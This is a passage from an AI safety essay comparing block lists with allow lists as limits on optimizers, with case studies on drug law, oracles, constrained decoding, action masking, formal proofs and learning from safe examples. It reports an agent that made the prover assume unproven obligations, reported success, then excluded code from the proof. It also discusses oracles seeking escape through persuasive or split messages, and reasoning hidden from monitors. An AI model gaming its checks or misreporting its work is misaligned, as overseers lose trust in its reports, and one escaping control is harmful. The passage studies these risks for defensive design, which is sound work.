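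The accident also matters for the repair cycle. In the happiness story, the programmers can write each new ban only because they see the AI's plan in time, and penalising visible plans makes plans harder to see. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why.

### Britain's ban on legal highs

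People also look for ways around bans. Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, the result is often a similar practice that barely obeys the letter of the law, though it warns that humans obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. Britain's experience with recreational drugs is about the closest real parallel to the heroin story, and it includes a switch from a block list to something like an allow list.

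The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls particular substances. When the government added one, shops openly sold new drugs with slight chemical differences as "legal highs". In 2015, policing minister Mike Penning promised that a new law would "put an end to the game of cat and mouse", as quoted in Left Foot Forward's *Remember ministers said a blanket ban on anything psychoactive* (2018).

The Psychoactive Substances Act came into force in May 2016. By default, it bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that can have a psychoactive effect. The exemptions include medicines, alcohol, caffeine and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. A chemist can no longer make a drug legal to sell by slightly changing the molecule, because the Act defines these substances by their effect on a person.

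The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the Act took effect. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so the review had no unaffected region for comparison and couldn't prove that the Act caused the differences.

Some of the results were good. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the new drugs, and open sale in shops largely ended. Most British online sellers removed the drugs from their sites or closed before the law took effect. Prices appear to have risen and availability to have fallen, although most of the evidence for this comes from interviews and similar research. Use among adults fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24, and the reviewers thought the Act might be responsible for much of the fall.

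The new boundary also withstood challenges in court. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, that it wasn't psychoactive, and that synthetic cannabinoids weren't psychoactive either, but the courts rejected all three arguments. The reviewers found no sign of the needless exclusions that refusal by default can easily cause. They knew of no harm to trade in exempt substances, and the government hadn't needed to amend the list of exemptions.

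Other things didn't improve:

- New substances kept appearing, according to a small number of forensic samples.
- Street dealers became the main source of the drugs, especially synthetic cannabinoids, though surveys suggested that recreational users still bought from shops and the internet. Sales on the dark web didn't seem to suffer much.
- Use among children under 16 showed no statistically significant change, and adult use of nitrous oxide seemed unaffected.
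- Use in prisons stayed widespread and in some cases increased. Use of synthetic cannabinoids among homeless people also remained high.
- The drugs became more potent, as they did worldwide.
- Some vulnerable users moved to traditional drugs, but nobody had good figures on how many.
- Related deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

The Home Office concluded that the Act appeared to have achieved most of its main aims. Transform, a group that campaigns for drug reform, interpreted the same review as an admission of extensive failure in its response, *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). They disagree partly about which aims matter most. Open sale and adult use fell, but the government failed to stop the flow of new substances, which was the aim closest to Yudkowsky's argument.

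The reviewers suggested two reasons why new drugs kept coming. The 1971 Act carries heavier penalties than the 2016 Act, so a dealer still gains by selling something the older law doesn't name. The market is also global, and chemists may be designing drugs to escape other countries' laws. In both explanations, a block list is still in force somewhere and people are still looking for drugs it doesn't cover. If that is right, the continued flow of new drugs is poor evidence against refusing by default.

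Street dealing is a different problem because the law only penalizes it, and some people will break the law if the profit is large enough. An optimizer can't choose an option that designers have removed from its domain. So the British experience supports the claim that people search around a block list, but it isn't evidence of how well an allow list would work as a hard limit.

### When a block list is enough

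A route planner that has to avoid a closed bridge needs only a block list. The route over that bridge scored well because it was short, which has nothing to do with the closure, so there is no reason to expect the planner's next choice to be closed too. It will probably cross the river at the next bridge, which is what the driver wants. With heroin, the same effect on the brain produces the high score and causes the harm, so a close substitute is likely to score well and be harmful too. A designer considering a block list should therefore ask whether the reason for banning an option is also the reason it scores well.

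A block list also works when people can judge every candidate, as in tic-tac-toe. No candidate is left unjudged, so an allow list would admit the same set. This stops being true if the domain grows, and somebody then has to judge the new candidates before the search can use them.

An incomplete block list can be good enough when mistakes are minor, obvious and easy to undo. Someone who bans a song from a music service may soon hear another just as bad, but they can ban that too, having lost only a minute or two. The listener keeps patching the list, as in the happiness story, but here nobody needs to catch the bad choice in advance. An allow list would make the listener approve every song before hearing it, which would defeat the purpose of the service.

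Designers can also use a block list inside an allow list. For example, an organisation can allow all programs from a trusted publisher but block their old, flawed versions. If it misses one, staff may run a flawed program, but only one from a trusted publisher.

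## Building a domain that contains no unsafe candidates

Designers must describe the safe candidates before they can confine a search to them. They can write out every permitted answer, or write a grammar that produces only permitted text. They can compute which actions to allow in each situation, or admit a program only if it comes with a proof. Each method sets a hard limit, but the domain can still contain an unsafe candidate if the designers were wrong about what they permitted.

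### A short menu of answers

In AI safety, an oracle is a system whose only action is to answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make three pessimistic assumptions about an oracle: it can be arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one message it could send would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can send any message will send one that gets it released.

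A "low-bandwidth oracle" has to choose from a list $L$ of answers that people have checked beforehand. In the extreme case, $L$ contains only "yes" and "no". A choice among $n$ answers conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit and a choice among 32 answers at most five. A persuasive letter takes thousands of bits, so an oracle limited to 32 harmless answers cannot write one.

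If designers want more open-ended answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages. This saves them from reading every answer, but safety depends on that estimate.

The oracle also needs a reward. Suppose $L$ is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

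where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. The reward has to depend on this one answer only. If the oracle could gain from what happens many questions later, it might send a dangerous message in harmless pieces.

Two oracles can cause the same trouble. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a vetted list of 32, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. (Sequences of permitted actions raise a similar problem.)

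A menu limits how much information an answer can contain, but it doesn't necessarily limit the answer's effects. A one-bit answer can start a war if the question is whether to launch a missile. An answer can also make itself true, for example if investors buy the shares that the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

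In ordinary software too, restricting a model's domain to an allow list works better than asking the model to stay on the list. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that sorts car complaints into 24 categories. The prompt listed the categories, but the model often answered with something else. Software that made any other answer impossible raised the model's quality score on this task by 0.35.

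### A grammar that cannot express the unwanted

Writing out every allowed answer is impractical when there are millions, but a grammar describes them all with a few rules. For example, designers could give a database assistant a grammar with a rule for reading records but none for deleting them.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A parser, which keeps track of where the text stands in the grammar, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

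$$P_C(t) = \frac{P(t)}{Z} \text{ if } t \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example from a language for operations on binary numbers. After the model writes "(bv", the only operators it can still be writing are bvand, bvor and bvlshr. With invented probabilities, the next step looks like this:

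| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| o | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| l | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.50 | 0 |

The procedure needs access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that OpenAI's service did not provide them at the time, so outside users could not use the method. OpenAI has since built a version of the method into the service.

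Masking can distort the model's choices because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how many there are. Özgü and colleagues show this with a grammar that permits 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce each permitted one 1/17 of the time. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it starts with 0 half the time and 00000 is then the only permitted string. Their correction estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. It brought the model much closer to the right probabilities and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

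Researchers have disagreed about whether masking makes answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a particular format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the masking itself lowered it by 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did far worse when a grammar enforced formats other than the common data format JSON.

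*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared masked and unmasked models given the same prompt and required format. The masked models were at least as accurate as the unmasked ones. Rules about the answer itself improved accuracy most, by up to 17.4 points. For example, one puzzle asks for the last letters of several names, and if there are four names, the rule requires exactly four letters.

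They also prove that, given the same prompt and preceding reasoning, masking the answer cannot make a correct answer less likely if the grammar permits it. This is because each step divides the probability of an allowed token by $Z$, which is at most 1. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, the model cannot give it.

Excluding valid candidates can make an optimizer's results worse. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a checker for the programming language TypeScript that didn't support calling a function before its definition, which TypeScript allows. In one problem, the natural next step was to call a function named isPalindrome. The checker blocked it, so the model wrote isNaN, an existing function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. For the most capable model in that experiment,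 the share of programs that passed all their tests fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

In a simpler language for configuration files, a complete grammar raised a small model's rate of exact answers from 31.3% to 48.1%. The same grammar made no difference to a much larger model, but when Biagiola and colleagues also banned the optional space before the equals sign, the larger model's rate fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Banning comments caused no such drop. Each exclusion is worth measuring, because a designer could easily have guessed that the space mattered less than the comments. Training can recover some of the loss. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains models under the grammar they will have to use, which improved their constrained output by 9.8 points on average.

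These experiments measure usefulness, and a grammar that produces useful text can still permit harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those words and left ten substitutes such as "good" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell only from 82–95% to 76–86%. They see this as promising for content filtering, since a model can still be helpful without the banned words. It also means that banning words does little to stop a model from expressing the same message in other words. The database assistant has a similar weakness, because in some databases a command that reads records can call a function that changes them, so its designers would have to exclude those functions too.

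AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. Users mark the parts of the program that can change as "evolve blocks", and the rest stays fixed. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* advises users to write as many hard constraints as possible into the fixed code, and suggests penalties for softer preferences. It also warns against narrowing the search so far that a simpler method would work.

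Fixed code constrains editable code only where the two interact. The guide tells users who want a particular software package to import it in the fixed code. But editable code can normally import other packages, so a user who needs to guarantee that none are used should also check the editable code or leave other packages uninstalled.

### Masking actions instead of penalizing them

In reinforcement learning, the permitted choices often change from moment to moment. For example, a game character can open a door only when standing next to one. Designers can give the agent a new list of permitted actions, called a mask, at each step, or they can let it try anything and deduct points for invalid actions.

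*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a small strategy game where a worker collects resources. The agent's neural network gives each action a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces an invalid action's score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. If four actions start at 25% each and the mask removes one, the other three rise to about 33% each and the masked one falls to practically zero. Training then does not change the masked action's original score.

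Bigger maps have many more invalid actions. The agent has to choose a square containing a unit it can command, and usually only two squares do. A random choice is right 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón tried deductions of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per invalid action. The average scores over four runs were:

| Map | Masking | Best result with a penalty | Mask removed after training |
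|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents earned their first point within 0.1% of the training time, while the penalized ones needed between 0.4% and 3.4%. Even on the smallest map, agents with the 1-point penalty scored nothing. Huang and Ontañón think such a large penalty discouraged exploration.

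*VAM* (2026), which applies masking to chess, points out that in theory a penalty becomes a hard limit as it grows without bound, because the best strategy then never breaks the rule. But an agent still has to learn that strategy, and a very large penalty can stop it from learning anything useful.

Invalid actions in the game were wasted but harmless, so the comparison is good evidence that masking speeds up learning but little evidence about safety. The mask was also incomplete, since it covered only the choice of which unit to command and which unit to attack.

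Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why agents without masks do so badly. Imagine an agent that has to walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the end. "Descend" fails everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely. The network uses many of the same internal numbers in every situation, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent has not reached yet. For a simplified kind of network, they prove that the probability of the action there is at most

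$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the suppression that has built up during training. With ten actions and $K = 5$, the agent would try to descend less than 0.07% of the time.

Masking prevents this, but the agent then never has to learn which actions are valid, which is a problem if the mask is missing later, as the last column of the table shows. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict the mask as well. Agents using the predicted mask scored 43.2, against 43.9 with the true one. This is an excellent result for a game. Where an invalid action could injure somebody, the designers would also need to know which actions the predicted mask wrongly permits, and they can't learn that from the average score.

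Designers can also combine a mask or another safety check with a penalty. In the pendulum and quadrotor experiments described earlier, Krasowski and colleagues found that deducting points whenever the safety check intervened improved training. The check kept the agent safe, so the penalty was needed only to train the agent to require fewer corrections.

A mask can encode human opinions as well as facts. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses one mask to exclude impossible moves, such as putting an item in a full storage lane, and others to enforce human rules of thumb about which possible move is best. Masking makes a bad rule of thumb hard to discover, because the agent never tries the moves that would show the rule is bad.

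### Admitting only what comes with a proof

Designers can also admit a program only if software can verify a proof that it meets a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The prover breaks this claim into many small statements, called proof obligations, and designers exclude the program if any of them is false or the prover can't settle it. A proof covers every possible input, not only those somebody tested.

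*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in this way. The prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. For most modules, these ruled out errors such as numerical overflow or reading outside a block of memory, but didn't establish that the module computed the right thing. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore check which property it covers.

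One agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, and swapped two of the inputs to each encryption key. Every proof obligation passed because none specified the order of the inputs. The initial connection also appeared to work, and the mistake was found only when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independently written program. In another module, the agent wrote an encoder that worked only for the smallest of several settings. It also passed every obligation, but published test values for the larger settings revealed the error.

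A prover checks a program only against its specification, so it cannot detect when the specification differs from what people want. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but an AI-written specification required only that the two numbers not both be even. The specification therefore accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. A prover could correctly certify that a program returning this wrong answer meets the specification.

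Such errors may be fairly rare. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) examined 188 machine-written specifications and found 150 equivalent to the reference versions and three incorrect. Most of the others it describes differed in defensible ways. But *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited another set of AI-written specifications and found that missing constraints outnumbered wrong ones among the errors of meaning. Missing constraints are more worrying here because they can only enlarge the domain. Even rare errors matter, because a strong search can magnify them.

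The optimizer also must not be able to change the specification. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume they were true, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned those commands, but the agent later excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Banning exclusions entirely wasn't practical because some code, such as network connections, has to be left out of the proof.

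Even with a correct specification, the proofs in this project depend on other assumptions. They apply to the source code, so a faulty compiler could still turn a correct program into a bad one. They also don't cover timing, so a program that computes the right result can still leak a secret key through how long it takes to run. Philipp used separate tools to test for such leaks.

AI has greatly reduced the human effort that proofs require. Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. From this single comparison, he estimates that AI reduces the effort by a factor of 20 to 40. People still have to review the specification, and that review could have caught the SSH mistake.

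### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Main effort | Domain it leaves | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Judging every answer | Small | Each answer is safe in the situation where people use it |
| Grammar | Writing and testing the rules | Often unlimited | Everything the rules can produce is safe |
| Action mask | Computing the permitted actions at every step | Changes with the situation | The mask is right about the current situation and each action's effects |
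| Proof | Writing the specification, finding proofs and reviewing both | Every program the prover can certify | The specification captures what people need, and the prover, compiler and hardware work correctly |

Each answer added to a menu takes more work, but a mistaken judgment usually lets in only one bad answer. A single mistake in a grammar or specification can let in an unlimited number. A menu is therefore a good choice when a few dozen answers are enough. Larger domains require general rules, and designers should spend much of their effort looking for unsafe candidates that those rules permit.

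Philipp's agents wrote in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada suitable for formal analysis. By limiting what the agents can write, the language also makes the remaining programs easier for the prover to check.

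## Learning the boundary from safe examples

People can often recognise a safe candidate without being able to write a rule for one. A cook can point to hundreds of safe meals but can't list every property that makes a meal safe. Designers who can't write the rule can show a learning program some safe examples and have it infer one. But many rules fit the same examples and classify other candidates differently.

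Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, which sets out an idea of Yudkowsky's, illustrates this with numbers. A person has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits | Largest number it admits |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | None |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
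| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, so a learning program would probably choose it. But it also admits −1 and $9^{999}$, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. An optimizer looking for the largest number in this domain would go far past 19 and never finish. Under any of the other rules, it would return 19.

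The last rule only memorizes the examples, so it is an ordinary allow list and can never admit anything new. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple and conservative, meaning it admits as little as possible beyond the examples. The two middle rules qualify to some degree, but they disagree about 9 and 15, and the person's answers don't show which is right.

### The burrito problem

Suppose an AI is superhumanly good at engineering, and somebody shows it five burritos and five objects that aren't burritos, then asks for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If no example contained poison, the simplest rule that separates the two groups won't include a condition about poison. A burrito full of botulinum toxin could then satisfy it.

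The designers could add a burrito with botulinum to the examples and label it bad. The AI might learn to avoid botulinum but still use ricin. If they add a burrito with ricin, the AI might use radioactive iodine. This repeats the repair cycle of a block list, with labelled examples in place of written bans, and the designers still have to think of every poison.

The good burritos, however, contain no botulinum, ricin or radioactive iodine, nor any poison unknown to the designers. A rule that stays close enough to these burritos excludes all of those poisons at once, which is the main attraction of learning from safe examples.

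It only works if "close" is measured by the features that matter. A commenter on the post *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines an AI that has seen millions of good and bad burritos. None of them contains a self-replicating nanobot, because nobody has built one. A burrito with one nanobot inside matches the good burritos in every other way, so simple clustering would group it with them. The author replied that an AI could learn for itself which features matter, but wasn't sure that a million scans of burritos would teach it what is safe for humans. The author would trust the AI more if it had also observed what happens to people who eat them.

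Measuring closeness atom by atom would be worse. According to a comment on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, most arrangements of atoms that are closer to one example burrito than to any other would be toxic. Permitting only exact copies doesn't solve the problem either, because copying a burrito atom by atom takes nanotechnology, which the designers want the AI to avoid.

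Yudkowsky adds that the rule has to describe burritos, not pictures of burritos, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. He would also apply the same approach to how the AI makes them. In a conservative plan, the AI buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them. If a plan needs an unusual step, the AI can flag that step for a person to check.

One reader asked whether all this amounts to a classifier that tries very hard to avoid false positives. Another suggested counting each false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. The number puzzle shows why that isn't enough. The rule "all odd numbers" produces no false positives on the seven numbers the person judged, so the heavier penalty has no effect on it. Yudkowsky answered that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, so the AI has to stay very close to the ones they approved.

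### Is a narrow rule the right fix?

Christiano (2016) thought it would be more natural for the AI to consider many guesses about what "burrito" means, then make whatever is most likely to be a burrito across all of them. Yudkowsky worried that this maximum might lie beyond any real burrito. For example, if the bad examples are stale and the good ones fresh, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and go on to produce something fresher than any real burrito.

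The answer depends on which guesses the AI considers. Suppose it assigns 70% probability to "at least as fresh as the examples" and 30% to "about as fresh as the examples". A normal fresh burrito satisfies both guesses and an absurdly fresh one satisfies only the first, so the AI makes the normal one. Without the second guess, the AI has no reason to prefer the normal burrito. Yudkowsky accepted that considering enough guesses might be a form of conservatism, but he thought that building conservatism in directly might be easier.

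Three days later, Christiano (2016) raised a more basic objection. He distinguished between hoping that an AI will generalize "burrito" as intended and having a process that people can run to judge whether something is a burrito. He felt hopeless about the first, but thought that a working judge would leave little need for special research on conservative concepts. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, an AI rewarded by the judge will learn it anyway, because sticking to definite burritos earns high reward.

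Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't take over and that could detect poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano replied that the key question was how powerful the judge has to be. If it only has to be somewhat more powerful than the burrito maker, this is probably practical, because people don't need to judge every burrito. Judging 1% of them with 50 times the resources used to make one increases the total resources used by half. He thought a somewhat more powerful judge would probably be enough, but he described finding a strategy that lets the judge win as the biggest open problem for his approach.

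Christiano's distinction is useful because a process that can check a candidate provides much better evidence than hoping that training generalizes. But spot checks mainly help with training, and they don't protect a person who eats one of the 99% of burritos that nobody judged. When a single mistake is serious, designers still need to check every candidate or keep the domain narrow.

Biased examples cause a different problem. Taylor's post proposes learning the distribution of natural burritos, sampling from the part of it that the AI can make, and measuring how unnatural the result is. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) imagines that a burst of cosmic rays has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in food, so every example burrito contains a lot of it. The level has fallen by the time the AI makes its own burritos, and no ordinary burrito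 fits the learned pattern. The AI could match the pattern by filling its burritos with nanomachines that remove some of the ordinary carbon, which raises the proportion of carbon-14. If some of the examples had contained bits of tin foil, the learned pattern might even tolerate the metal in the nanomachines.

Taylor asked whether burritos full of nanomachines would be very unnatural anyway. Armstrong agreed, but answered that the learned pattern allows them, while it rules out every normal burrito because of the carbon. The story is contrived, and Armstrong said he should perhaps have chosen a better one, but its general point still holds. If the safe examples share an accidental feature, the rule can exclude the ordinary safe candidates, and a strong search may then find a dangerous candidate that has the feature. When no ordinary candidate passes, it would be safer to stop and collect new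 examples than to give the AI more options.

Taylor had already noted a milder version of this problem. Every new way of making burritos produces some that the old ways rarely would, and most of these are harmless. A system that must stay close to the old distribution could end up unable to act.

Yudkowsky also warned that if people rely on his proposal, conservatism, to control a powerful search, the search may find a loophole in the definition of "conservative". A learned boundary is an allow list that can contain errors, and searching for the best candidate magnifies them. He suggested referring unusual steps to a person, which has the usual problems of human checking. He also suggested treating a candidate as suspicious if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the search is looking for. Such a property is hard to define, because everything the AI plans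 is special in at least the sense that the AI planned it.

A conservative result can also be a bad one. An early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. If the AI learned a simple rule from these examples, it might cover everything in tiny molecular smileys. A more conservative rule might require real people to feel real pleasure, produced in ways that already exist, but Arbital points out that those ways include heroin.

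### Learning limits from safe behaviour

Researchers have proved that some learned domains are safe, at the price of strong assumptions. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, start from several policies (ways of behaving) that are known to be safe. They describe each policy $\pi$ by a list of numbers $f(\pi)$, such as a driver's typical speed and distance from the car ahead. They then admit every policy whose numbers are a weighted average of those of the demonstrated policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$:

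$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

Suppose one safe driver averages 40 km/h and keeps 20 metres from the car ahead, while another averages 80 km/h and keeps 50 metres. The rule allows 60 km/h at 35 metres, halfway between the two. It rejects 80 km/h at 20 metres, even though each number comes from a safe driver. Separate limits on speed and distance would have allowed that combination.

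The proof assumes that each safety limit applies to a weighted sum of these numbers. If two policies keep such a sum below its limit, any average of the two does as well. The demonstrators can have different, unknown goals. In one illustration, some drivers turn left and others turn right, and the system uses the limits it learned from them to drive straight.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that their safe set is as large as possible. Any policy outside it would break some conceivable set of safety limits that all the demonstrators obeyed. So designers who want to allow more policies need information beyond the demonstrations, or they must accept some risk.

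However, the numbers have to capture everything relevant to safety. A driver who runs red lights at an average of 60 km/h and 35 metres would satisfy the rule above, because the rule doesn't cover red lights. The proof therefore assumes that the hardest part of the burrito problem, knowing what to measure, is already solved. The limits also apply to averages over time, so a policy can meet all of them and still occasionally do something dangerous.

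Safe demonstrations can also reveal what is unsafe. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) look for paths the demonstrator could have taken that score better on the demonstrator's own objective. If a driver takes a 12-minute route when a 10-minute one seems available, the quicker route presumably breaks some rule. The method requires knowing that objective. It also identifies only part of the unsafe region, so a planner that avoids just that part is using an incomplete block list.

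### Designs that fool a model

Engineers and scientists often have a similar problem with designs. They have a fixed set of old designs with measured results and want a better one, but new tests are slow, expensive or dangerous. This is called offline model-based optimization. The usual approach is to train a surrogate model $\hat f$ to predict a design's score, then improve a design $x$ in small steps in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

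$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla \hat f(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The search tends to drift away from the old designs toward ones whose value the surrogate overestimates, which is the extremal Goodhart problem described earlier. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this objective hacking in their review of the field, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*.

An influential early remedy was to make the surrogate pessimistic about such designs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, find them by running the search during training. They start from old designs, take 50 steps uphill on the current surrogate, and collect the designs where the steps end. Then they train the surrogate to reduce

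$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the old designs, $y$ is a measured score and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is an average over the designs that the search found. The first part is ordinary training, which brings predictions close to the measurements. The second part lowers predictions for the designs the search found and raises them for the old ones, so that the surrogate doesn't become pessimistic about everything.

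The number $\alpha$ sets how pessimistic the surrogate is. If it is too small, the search can still find designs that the surrogate scores too highly, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the old designs. Trabucco and colleagues let training adjust $\alpha$ to keep the gap between the two averages below a chosen limit. The final search starts from the best old design and takes the same 50 steps, so it stays roughly where they trained the surrogate to be pessimistic.

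Tests of the conservative models covered seven design tasks, including proteins, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one. The conservative models came within one standard deviation of the top result on four tasks. Their normalized average score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the runner-up, which averaged several ordinary surrogates. They were the only method whose best design beat the best old design on every task.

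The median proposal was much less impressive, and on three tasks it was worse than the best design already in the data. When the task was to set a hopping robot's controller, the median scored 0.375, while the best controller in the data scored 1.0. The method is therefore useful to someone who can test 128 designs, but someone who has to use a proposal untested may do better to keep the best existing design.

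On average, the surrogate provably doesn't overestimate the scores of the designs the search finds, given a large enough $\alpha$ and assumptions about how smoothly the scores vary. It can still overestimate the score of an individual design. These models change the objective but don't restrict the domain, so the search can still choose a strange design if its predicted score is high enough.

*Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) uses a second model to score how much each design resembles the old ones. It limits how far the new designs' average score can fall below the average for a reference set based on the old designs. This is closer to a limit on the domain, but because it applies to an average, one very unusual design could pass in a batch of ordinary ones.

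### A limit on distance

A stricter method is to reject every design that is too far from the data. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, did this for glider wings. They simulated 150,000 combinations of wing and flight conditions and trained a surrogate on about half of them. Each combination has 12 features, such as wing area and speed, which they rescaled so that all of them vary by similar amounts. A new wing's distance $d_{20}$ is its average distance from the 20 nearest training examples $x_i$, and the wing can pass only if

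$$d_{20}(x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lVert x-x_i\rVert \le 1.38104$$

The designers chose the limit so that 95% of the 15,000 simulations they had set aside fall within it. It will therefore needlessly reject about one ordinary wing in twenty.

The search then compared 16,384 new wing shapes at three speeds. The distance limit admitted 13,418 of them. Other requirements, such as enough lift and acceptable loads where the wing joins the body, reduced the number to 2,998. Fath Lipaei and colleagues committed to 20 of these before simulating each one at all three speeds. All 60 simulations met every requirement. In 58 of them, all 14 quantities used in the search fell within their predicted ranges, and in the other two the drag was less than 2% above its range.

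All 60 simulations were of wings inside the distance limit, so these excellent results don't show how much the limit contributed. Tests on a separate set of deliberately unusual cases, most of them beyond the limit, give indirect evidence that it matters. The surrogate's error was 2.7 times as large on these cases as on ordinary ones, and its predicted ranges held for all 14 quantities in only 74% of them, compared with 95% of ordinary cases.

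The test was also fairly easy. The search sampled shapes from within the same bounds as the training data, so it could not reach very unusual shapes. The software used for both the training data and the new simulations can't model stalling or the friction of air against the wing, so a wing that passed could still fly badly.

Distance can't detect problems in features it doesn't measure, just as a burrito rule that doesn't measure poison can't detect poison. Every wing in the study had the same cross-section, so cross-section isn't one of the 12 features. A wing with a terrible cross-section would have the same distance as a good wing that matched it on those 12 features. This did no harm in the study because the search couldn't change the cross-section. If designers later let the search change it, the old limit wouldn't exclude bad cross-sections.

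A small distance from safe examples is also weaker evidence of safety when small changes can have large effects. Kim and colleagues note that changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties. A distance limit that works well for wings, whose behaviour mostly changes smoothly with shape, could admit dangerous proteins that differ only slightly from safe ones.

### How far old data can take a search

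Methods for offline optimization have improved since 2021, and so has the theory of when they fail. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on where a surrogate has to be accurate. Average accuracy isn't enough, because the few designs a surrogate gets wrong may be among the best, just as the few options a list misses may be among the highest scorers.

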